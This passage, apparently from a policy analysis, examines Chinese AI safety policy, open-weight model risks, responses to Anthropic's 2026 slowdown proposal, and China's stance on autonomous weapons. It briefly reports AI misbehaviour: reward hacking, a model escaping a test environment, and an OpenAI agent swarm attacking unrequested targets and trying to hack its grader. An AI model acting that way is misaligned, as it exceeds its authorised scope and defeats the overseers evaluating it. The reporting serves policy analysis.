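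DeepSeek's reason for staying out is unknown, and signing would not have proved much, because companies can ignore the commitments without penalty. As of late 2025, no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

The companies' actions in 2026 are more informative. Concordia AI reported steps by three of them that autumn, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) covered a fourth. The last column is a judgement of what each company could lose by taking the step.

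| Company | Step | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Released its GLM-5.3 model in stages | Slower growth in users |
| Moonshot | Curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks | Some legitimate security customers |
| DeepSeek | Worked on "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to score well on a task | Little, since customers want reliable agents anyway |
| ByteDance | Set up a top-level department for AI data and safety | Staff and money, though much of the work improves training data |

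None of these is a large sacrifice, but the steps by Z.ai and Moonshot go beyond what China's rules require. ByteDance's department is probably less impressive than it sounds, because it grew out of a global data team and most of its reported work is finding, generating and cleaning data for the company's models.

Among Chinese companies, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has gone furthest on paper in addressing AI risk. It was the first to sign the Seoul commitments, and in November 2026 it and Concordia AI published guidance on open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the product. But once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and share the modified model, and the developer may never find out.

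The guidance recommends a lower warning threshold for models whose weights will be published. For example, two companies may have models that are equally good at finding weaknesses in software, but one keeps its model on its own servers while the other plans to publish the weights. Under the guidance, the second company should treat the ability as dangerous earlier, because it cannot intervene once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues also want developers to consider how well society could withstand the harm.

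Their list of risks leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's general framework does cover it. Their reasoning is open to question, because if a model resisted shutdown, a company could withdraw it from its own servers, but nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

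Most Chinese companies still treat safety as a matter of following government rules, according to what Graylin heard from labs at the 2026 conference. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip controls make this worse, because labs short of computing power test their models less thoroughly. This is probably partly true, since thorough testing uses the same scarce chips as training. But the argument also suits people who want more chips, and a company that uses its limited supply on the next model shows that it values the new model more than testing.

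American companies publish more, although their documents also have weaknesses. In July 2026 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five American or American-owned companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

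*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report, gives the same impression of the gap between the two countries' companies. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the CAC. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University jointly led the report, which appeared in November. For company frameworks built around dangerous capabilities, it cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. From China it cites documents such as Baidu's on infrastructure security and Alibaba Cloud's on the security of its model platform. A Chinese-led team had every reason to include a Chinese company in the first group if it knew of a good example.

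The writers go further on superintelligence than any Chinese regulator has. They say there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that people could control it, and that research, development and use that could lead to it "should be approached cautiously" until developers have established adequate safety. They also want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to consider postponing it if the results are bad. But among present dangers, they rank misuse, false information and failures in critical systems above catastrophe, because these already do widespread harm.

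The contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or ByteDance. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any contributor's position, so its advice on superintelligence does not bind Baidu or Tencent. The report is also gentle with Chinese developers. Its examples of models that crossed the limits of a test come from OpenAI and Anthropic, although a Chinese model had got past a British test environment in August.

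### How warnings reach the leadership

Chinese scientists have better access to policymakers than Chinese executives do. Academics fill the government's advisory committees, and ministries consult them when drafting policy, whereas in the United States technology executives often dominate the debate. A few scientists speak to the top leaders in person. Gao led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI. His paper on catastrophic risk came three years later, and there is no public record of whether he raised such risks at the session.

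One phrase about AI safety passed from expert advisers to Xi. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, which Xue chaired, issued ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". The norms drew little attention outside the field. In October 2023 Xi put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, and he has since used them in Shanghai and at the White House. After the Shanghai speech in July 2026, a leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me".

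A leader can borrow a phrase without giving anything up, and this one suits a Party that wants control for its own reasons. The experts' more demanding proposals have had less success. China does not require companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as Yao and Xue proposed, and nobody in power took up the pause that Huang and Zeng signed for. American leaders ignored these proposals too.

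China's leaders choose which experts to promote, so a scientist's rise may show only that leaders found the message useful. If scientists who worry about AI risk got jobs with some power over Chinese companies, that would be better evidence of influence.

Zhou chairs a new working group on AI safety in the standards committee TC260, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If his group wrote some of Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests into a standard that regulators enforced, companies would have to run them. In February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks to the benchmark it uses to test models. Triolo sees these institutions as a maturing network in which Shanghai builds the testing tools and Beijing works out which risks to test for. He is more optimistic than Graylin, but their accounts are compatible because Triolo is mostly describing the institutes and Graylin the companies.

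The economic doubters may have had the quickest success. In July 2025 Xi asked a meeting of officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Economists like Pan had been making a similar point. But Xi was complaining about duplication, and the government launched its AI+ plan the following month.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues proposed judging the safety experts' influence by how seriously top leaders took frontier safety at that summer's World AI Conference, and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and CnAISDA hosted its first plenary session devoted to AI safety, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) recorded. A year later Xi attended in person and spoke about loss of control. Concrete commitments have come more slowly. In mid-2026 there was still little public sign that Shanghai AI Laboratory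 could demand to see a company's model before release, or that its findings affected regulators' approval decisions.

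## Whether safety gives way to growth and to competition with the United States

Xi has adopted some of the safety experts' language, but Chinese companies can still release frontier models without testing them for catastrophic risks. Many observers conclude that China's leaders care more about beating the United States. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When safety conflicts with another goal, the other goal wins.
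2. That other goal is beating the United States.
3. So safety is secondary to the rivalry.

Safety here means protection from accidents, misuse and loss of control, not the Party's political security. Both premises have to hold for the same decisions. If safety gives way to economic growth in one decision and to political control in another, it may be a low priority without ranking below the rivalry with the United States in particular.

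The first premise is false as a claim about all AI, since regulators banned a profitable kind of companion app for children. It is more plausible for the most capable models.

Americans use a version of this argument to decide their own policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before AI escapes human control but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people who tell him this also say they are not China experts.

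### The AI+ targets

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, meant to spread AI through the economy, aims for the use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Shortly before the plan appeared, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) described AI+ as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helps people throughout the Chinese system raise money and support for AI projects. Liaoning province, for example, responded with a goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

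A campaign like this rewards officials for moving quickly. Singer and Sheehan write that provincial officials start AI projects partly to attract investment and show their competence. An official who reported that a system was too risky to use would presumably get less credit.

Even so, the targets are a weak test of the first premise, because using AI widely is different from building more dangerous AI. A hospital that consults DeepSeek about treatment plans creates risks for its patients, but it doesn't make the model better at hacking or more likely to resist shutdown. The targets also count smart devices, so part of the increase could come from people replacing their phones.

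The conflict between growth and safety may come later. If 90% of the economy depends on AI, withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous would cost far more than it would today, so officials would have a strong reason to leave it running.

The AI+ campaign already conflicts with Chinese officials' serious concern about unemployment. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writes that fear of AI displacing workers has risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party is also concerned about the public's fear. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, thinks China might be the first country to face these labour market changes because it is pushing adoption so hard. The campaign was still shaping policy in May 2026, when officials described their new policy on AI agents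 as a way to carry it out. So growth takes priority over this fear for now, though the government is still working out its response to job losses.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a better test, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi warned about loss of control and also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that some people had expected Chinese companies to stop publishing their models, because training had become so expensive and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. She takes the speech to mean that Xi wasn't ready to give up open source, whatever the safety concerns.

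The benefits of sharing models are large. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites a company report that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers have built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newspaper, a nationalist tabloid run by the state, presents these numbers as a success, and commercially they are. But Alibaba cannot correct or withdraw a great many of the copies now in use.

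In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cited media reports that China might limit foreign access to its open models. She couldn't tell whether officials were worried about misaligned AI or about losing technology and know-how to foreigners.

If officials limited access to a model because they feared what it might do, they would want to stop anyone from downloading it, including Chinese criminals, whereas if they wanted to protect Chinese technology, they would care mainly about foreigners. The draft export-control list of October 2026 would restrict transfers of powerful models abroad without requiring safety tests at home, so it seems aimed more at protecting technology. Officials had already treated AI know-how as an asset. Singer and Sheehan report that in 2025 some DeepSeek employees surrendered their passports because they had access to information that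 could count as state secrets.

Limiting foreign access to Chinese models could make the world safer even if the motive is commercial or strategic. It is hard to publish a model's weights for Chinese users only, so a serious attempt to block foreign access might force companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models.

Hanania makes a broader sceptical case in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* He asks why the Chinese state, which readily uses force to suppress things it thinks harmful, isn't already trying to slow AI research. As an example of this readiness, he cites the Chinese version of the trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which blurs out smoking, dancing and cleavage. But blurring a trailer requires almost no sacrifice, while slowing AI research would mean giving up a great deal. The comparison shows that Chinese leaders have the power to slow AI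 down but don't think the danger justifies that sacrifice at present. They may think the danger is still remote, or fear something else more.

### What safety loses to

The first premise therefore holds up fairly well for open-weight models, at least so far. The second is harder to defend, because growth, competition with the United States and political control often support the same policy. The most useful cases are those in which these goals support different policies. The entries in this table are judgements about which policy each goal would have supported.

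| Choice | Growth | Competition with the United States | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ adoption targets | For | For, but less directly | Mixed |
| Support for open-weight models | For: cheap models for Chinese users | For: weakens American companies' hold on the market | Against: users can remove the censorship |
| Crackdown on technology companies, 2020–22 | Against | Against | For |
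| Softer final rules on chatbots, 2023 | For | For | Against |
| Avoiding Nvidia's H200 chips | Against in the short run | For independence, against speed | Little effect |

Growth is the simplest explanation of AI+. Even if the United States had no AI industry, China would still have a weak economy and an ageing population, and its leaders would probably still want AI in factories and hospitals. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing wants AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. RAND found that discussion of AI in Beijing focused on such uses, while discussion in Washington was sometimes about a race to AGI.

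The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* gave a similar account in May 2025. The magazine wrote that Xi told officials at that April's Politburo session to think about everyday applications, which made AI sound more like electricity than nuclear weapons. But both accounts were written before Chinese models came so close to the American frontier, and China's leaders may have become more ambitious since.

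Competition better explains China's open-weight models. The Economist described one part of China's strategy as copying American advances and giving the results away, so that American companies could not keep a monopoly. Schaefer sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives. Growth also plays a part. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese provinces could never afford to train frontier models but can cheaply adapt an open one.

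The Party has sometimes put political control ahead of both growth and competition with the United States. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, officials suspended the financial company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wiped out much of the for-profit tutoring industry. None of this helped China compete with the United States. Officials seem to have thought China could withstand the damage, because the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021 and many people in the Party thought China had largely caught up in AI.

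NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling H200 chips to China, but that Beijing has avoided them so that it can develop its own chip industry. A government whose top priority was to reach the AI frontier first would surely have taken the chips. This also counts somewhat against McGuire's view that Beijing uses safety talks to get American technology, although Chinese officials may still want better chips than the H200, or the machines that make them.

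China's avoidance of Nvidia's H200 chips fits a desire not to depend on the United States much better than a desire to beat it. The difference matters for safety because a government that wanted only independence could accept a deal that left the two countries level, while a government determined to win could not.

### Two accounts of change over time

Singer and Sheehan explain China's shifting priorities as a cycle. Leaders loosen the rules and promote growth when they feel that China is behind in technology and the economy is weak, and they tighten control when they feel strong.

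- **2017 to early 2020.** Leaders thought China was catching up, so they spent heavily on AI and regulated it very little.
- **2020 to late 2022.** The economy was strong and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. The CAC wrote its first binding rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025.** ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Leaders loosened the rules.
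- **Since early 2025.** DeepSeek restored China's confidence in its technology, but the economy stayed weak.

The CAC loosened its rules on chatbots before finalizing them in July 2023. The April draft had required all of companies' training data and output to meet a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", which no large model could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. China also put off its plans for a general AI law.

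In this case, Chinese regulators loosened even political control a little, so their concessions to industry don't show a special disregard for accidents or loss of control.

According to Xiaomeng Lu, Chinese decision-makers thought regulating applications was enough while the gap between Chinese and American models was wide, and they took up frontier risks only as the gap closed.

| Situation | The cycle predicts | Lu's account predicts |
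|---|---|---|
| Models near the frontier, strong economy | Tighter control | More talk about frontier safety |
| Models near the frontier, weak economy | Pressure in both directions | More talk about frontier safety |
| Models well behind, weak economy | Looser rules | Less talk about frontier safety |

Since early 2025, China's technological confidence and economic growth have moved in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan wrote that this was happening for the first time since 2017 and made Beijing's next steps unusually hard to predict. Beijing then partly tightened regulation. Regulators wrote rules for companion apps but exempted the work and education tools that AI+ is meant to spread, and they still haven't produced a general AI law. Meanwhile, Xi talked much more about the risk of losing control of AI. Both the regulatory cycle and Lu's account fit this record, because the cycle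 is mostly about rules and Lu's account is mostly about what leaders say.

Neither account has much evidence yet. The cycle is based on three turning points, and before 2025 technology and the economy rose and fell together, so nobody can tell which drove the policy. Lu's account is based on a single shift. It could be tested if Chinese models fell far behind again, since it implies that talk of frontier risks would then fade.

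Tighter control would not necessarily mean more protection from catastrophe. After 2020, the CAC mostly tightened control over information, and a new round of tightening could focus on that again. Lu says that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models. Schaefer is more hopeful and expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

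Both accounts suggest that Chinese officials pay less attention to safety when China is further behind, so American chip controls that widened the gap could make them less cautious. Anthropic, however, argued in a May 2026 post on scenarios for 2028 that the United States would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first protected its lead in computing power. Falling further behind might make China more willing to bargain, but it would also give China more reason to rush.

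### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the whole industry slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

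He used the word "pacing" for a slower rate of progress that would give safety work time to keep up, and said it did not mean halting development. The plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
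3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the essay, Amodei also urged Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wanted tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies that remotely use data centres in other countries. NDTV reports that he also asked for measures to prevent "unauthorized distillation" by companies in authoritarian countries.

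These clauses were part of how the plan worked. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as explaining that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because China would otherwise pull ahead. If American companies are seven months ahead and China does not slow down, the Americans can give up at most seven months before China catches up. If chip controls widen the lead to twelve months, they can give up twelve. The plan therefore makes the American slowdown safer for Americans by holding China back, and Amodei wanted the lead to be "as large as possible".

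Chinese state media replied before the foreign ministry did. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global AI governance. It also argued on safety grounds that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development worldwide.

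On 14 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the essay. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese original is less clear. The Hong Kong news agency etnet quotes him as criticising people who spread "various threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事), which could mean stories about the threat from AI, from China, or both. English readers are likely to take "fear-mongering" as referring to AI, but China fits at least as well, since Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

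Guo sounded different the next day, when he responded to questions about the dangers that American researchers had described. He said that AI was developing at incredible speed and that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also mentioned the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released the day before, and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone. He did not say whether AI should develop more slowly.

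President Trump also refused to slow down AI development. He said on 13 September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. He also compared the warnings to a "global warming scam", according to ETV Bharat. However, etnet reports that he accepted that the government could set some guardrails.

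### The charge that safety talk serves containment

The Chinese charge against Amodei mirrors McGuire's charge against Beijing. Each accuses the other side of using safety to gain an advantage.

The charge has some basis. Amodei did tie safety to a larger American lead, as Anthropic had in May. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that, in practice, American policy treats a larger lead as always better. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably expect the chip controls to last indefinitely.

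Chinese commentators also suspect a commercial motive. The Global Times noted that the essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by selling shares were disclosed, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. One analyst it interviewed said the leading companies wanted to turn from "racers to rule-setters", since they could afford audits and safety tests that smaller rivals could not. The newspaper quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, making much the same complaint.

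In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. That is too strong, since Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did, which would make little sense if it only wanted to hold them back. Someone can also sincerely fear AI while wanting their own country to control it.

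The Global Times articles are also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think about the dangers of AI. The longer article presents China's open-weight models as the answer to American barriers, but doesn't mention the safety problem that nobody can recall such models once they are released.

### Why the rejection says little

Almost any Chinese government would have rejected Amodei's plan. One that didn't fear AI would see no reason to slow down, and even one that feared it greatly would object to chip controls that would keep China behind and would stay in place even if China agreed to slow its own companies.

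The method used earlier for speeches and rules shows how little the rejection should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere government would reject the plan with probability 0.95 and an instrumental one with probability 0.99. An observer who started at 50 percent would end at

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.475 / 0.97, or about 49 percent.

Nobody had made China an offer, either. Amodei runs a company and cannot bind the American government, and President Trump rejected the idea within days. If refusing to slow down proves that a government puts the rivalry first, the proof is clearer for Trump's government than for China's, because he gave the race with China as his reason.

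Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing is not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms, because it regards AI as central to national sovereignty and thinks calls for a slowdown are meant to lock in the American lead. The Greek news site Enikos, which relayed the report, also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume. Wagner points to the new framework's warnings about agents and self-improving AI. The two views are compatible, since Beijing could take these dangers seriously and still reject a slowdown on American companies' terms.

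Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang studied how Chinese officials and experts responded to earlier proposals for an AI slowdown. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require a slowdown. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that those statements got some coverage in the Chinese press but no official response. The government responded only when a proposal came with an attack on the Party and a call for tighter chip controls, and its criticism was overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China.

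That history supports the view that the Chinese government was rejecting the terms. It is also slight evidence against the view that Chinese leaders are deeply worried. A government that urgently wanted AI to slow down could have welcomed the summer's calls, or said on 15 September that it favoured pacing without the chip clauses, but Chinese officials did neither.

Zhuang and Sheehan found that experts outside the government were mostly sceptical of the plan. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that it could work. But some influential members of China's AI policy community said in conversations that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. They were speaking for themselves, so their comments show that pacing has supporters near the government, but not that leaders support it.

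### A fairer test

To reveal more about China's motives, a proposal would have to come from the American government and slow both countries without widening the gap between them. China could still refuse for a good reason, such as doubt that the Americans would comply, but a refusal would reveal more than it did in September.

Suppose a sincere government would refuse such an offer with probability 0.4 and an instrumental government would refuse it with probability 0.8. A refusal would then lower the observer's estimate of sincerity from 50 to about 33 percent, and an acceptance would raise it to 75 percent. These numbers are also invented, but an observer will learn more from an offer that a sincere government might accept than from one it would almost certainly refuse.

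The United States could make such an offer believable by going first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that America should pause AI research as soon as possible to "signal seriousness to China" and then negotiate, resuming only if talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. Amodei disagrees. He wrote on 30 November that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

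*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to push China towards a mutual deal. This might produce an agreement, but the agreement would be weak evidence that China's concern about AI risk is genuine, because a government with no fear of AI might also sign to end the threat.

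If American companies slowed down, Chinese progress would probably slow as well, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. They learn from American models by distillation, but also from published research and from techniques that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated in December 2026 that China was about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American ones. A slower Chinese industry would therefore not prove restraint. It would be much better evidence if a Chinese company held back a finished model for safety reasons.

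China's leaders could provide such evidence without any American proposal. They could require companies to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing a model's weights, and block the release of any model that failed. The rule would apply to downloads both in China and abroad, and Chinese companies would lose users abroad, where open-weight models have been most useful in the competition with the United States. Schaefer forecasts stricter release rules, but by early December 2026 China had not adopted a binding rule of this kind.

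## Military AI and human control of weapons

Limits on military AI might help another country win a war against China, unlike China's rules on chatbots, which slow its companies down and cost them money. If Chinese officers have to approve every drone strike and their opponents don't, Chinese forces may be too slow. The two senses of *anquan*, safety and security, conflict here because requiring a human decision may make a weapon safer for bystanders but leave the country that owns it less secure.

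Military commanders already want weapons they can control, so China can accept some limits on military AI without giving anything up. Its positions are evidence of concern about AI risk only where they would stop its armed forces from doing something they want to do.

### What the Chinese military wants

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages. The first focuses on machines, the second on networks and information, and the third on "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare, in which AI helps find targets, plan operations, coordinate drones and advise commanders. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was approaching. In 2022 Xi told the Party Congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

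Much of AI's appeal to the PLA is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Chen Hanghui, a Chinese army academic, has predicted a battlefield "singularity", when human minds can no longer keep up with machine combat, which would make an officer's approval of each attack the slowest step.

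Public procurement records show more ordinary uses of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related contracts that the PLA and state defence companies awarded in 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance and electronic warfare. CSET estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate predates ChatGPT and excludes secret programmes, so it shows that the PLA was serious about buying AI, but not how many decisions it intends to hand over to AI.

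In 2024 CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese military writers worried about poor data, weak testing, and sensors and networks that an enemy could jam or deceive. They also doubted that commanders could trust AI systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and some feared that a machine's mistake could escalate a crisis.

These articles were written for Chinese specialists, but most of the worries in them are about losing. An officer who thinks the PLA's AI is unreliable may want a bigger budget to fix it rather than limits on its use. The fear of escalation is different because better engineering doesn't remove it. Even a system that correctly identifies a hostile ship can sink it within seconds and start a war that neither government wanted.

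The Chinese Communist Party also wants to stay in control of weapons. Since Mao's time it has insisted that it "commands the gun", and a weapon that acts without human orders would weaken that command.

### The weapons China would ban

China set out its position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, in a paper for UN-backed talks in Geneva. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to ban "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable system has five characteristics:

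1. **Lethality.** It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. **No termination.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

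The paper suggests a treaty against systems with all five, modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, Gerald Mako argues that requiring all five makes the ban remarkably narrow. It would leave out many of the autonomous weapons now in development, including China's own.

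The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a wider ban. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, it would prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets human beings or whose effects people can't adequately predict or control.

| Weapon | Does China's ban cover it? | Does China call it acceptable? | Does the Red Cross ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
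| Finds and attacks tanks by itself, but obeys a stop command | No | Yes, if it follows the laws of war | Only if its effects are unpredictable |
| The same weapon, set to hunt soldiers | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Hunts tanks, and nobody can stop it once the enemy jams its radio | No | No | Perhaps |
| Learns in unexpected ways, ignores stop commands and kills anyone it meets | Yes | No | Yes |

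China would clearly ban only the last weapon, which hardly any army would want because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

China's definitions do not cover the third weapon. Its definition of an acceptable system is stricter than critics sometimes suggest, because people must be able to suspend the weapon "at any time". Taken literally, that would exclude a drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator. This ability is one of the main military reasons for making a drone autonomous, so China would give up something valuable if it bound itself to the standard. But the paper lets each country choose measures to suit its own situation, so nobody else could hold the PLA to it.

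China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. It wants the treaty negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and has 128 members. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls this the most appropriate forum and asks for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. There is a respectable argument for using a forum that includes the major military powers, since a treaty without them would restrain only weaker countries. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so China, like every other member, can veto a treaty there.

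### Votes and summit declarations

China has mostly abstained outside that forum. The table lists its votes at the UN General Assembly and its decisions at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding declarations.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM declaration, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining) | Abstained | For |
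| September 2024 | REAIM declaration, Seoul | Declined | Endorsed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (164, 6, 7) | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI in general (167, 5, 5) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (118, 9, 44) | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
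| October 2026 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (163, 5, 9) | Abstained | Against |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the 2025 votes, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records those from 2023. None of the resolutions would have forced China to give up a weapon. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons called on countries to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". China's abstentions therefore suggest that it wanted to limit the pace of even this preliminary work.

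Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity. China's abstentions fit that description because they let it avoid opposing a large majority of the world's governments while keeping its options open.

China endorsed the declaration at the first REAIM summit but declined to endorse those at the next two. Support from other countries had also fallen by the third. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted more than 50 endorsements for the first declaration, more than 60 for the second and 40 for the third, although the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that delegates attributed some of the reluctance to tension between the United States and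 Europe.

The United States and China both refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI. A Beijing Daily reporter gave strategic reasons for the American refusal, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Such reasons would explain China's refusal just as well.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

GZERO Media (2024) reported that the Seoul declaration of September 2024 included a pledge to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to join the declaration. Two months later in Peru, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the point in their written summaries, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố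 nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

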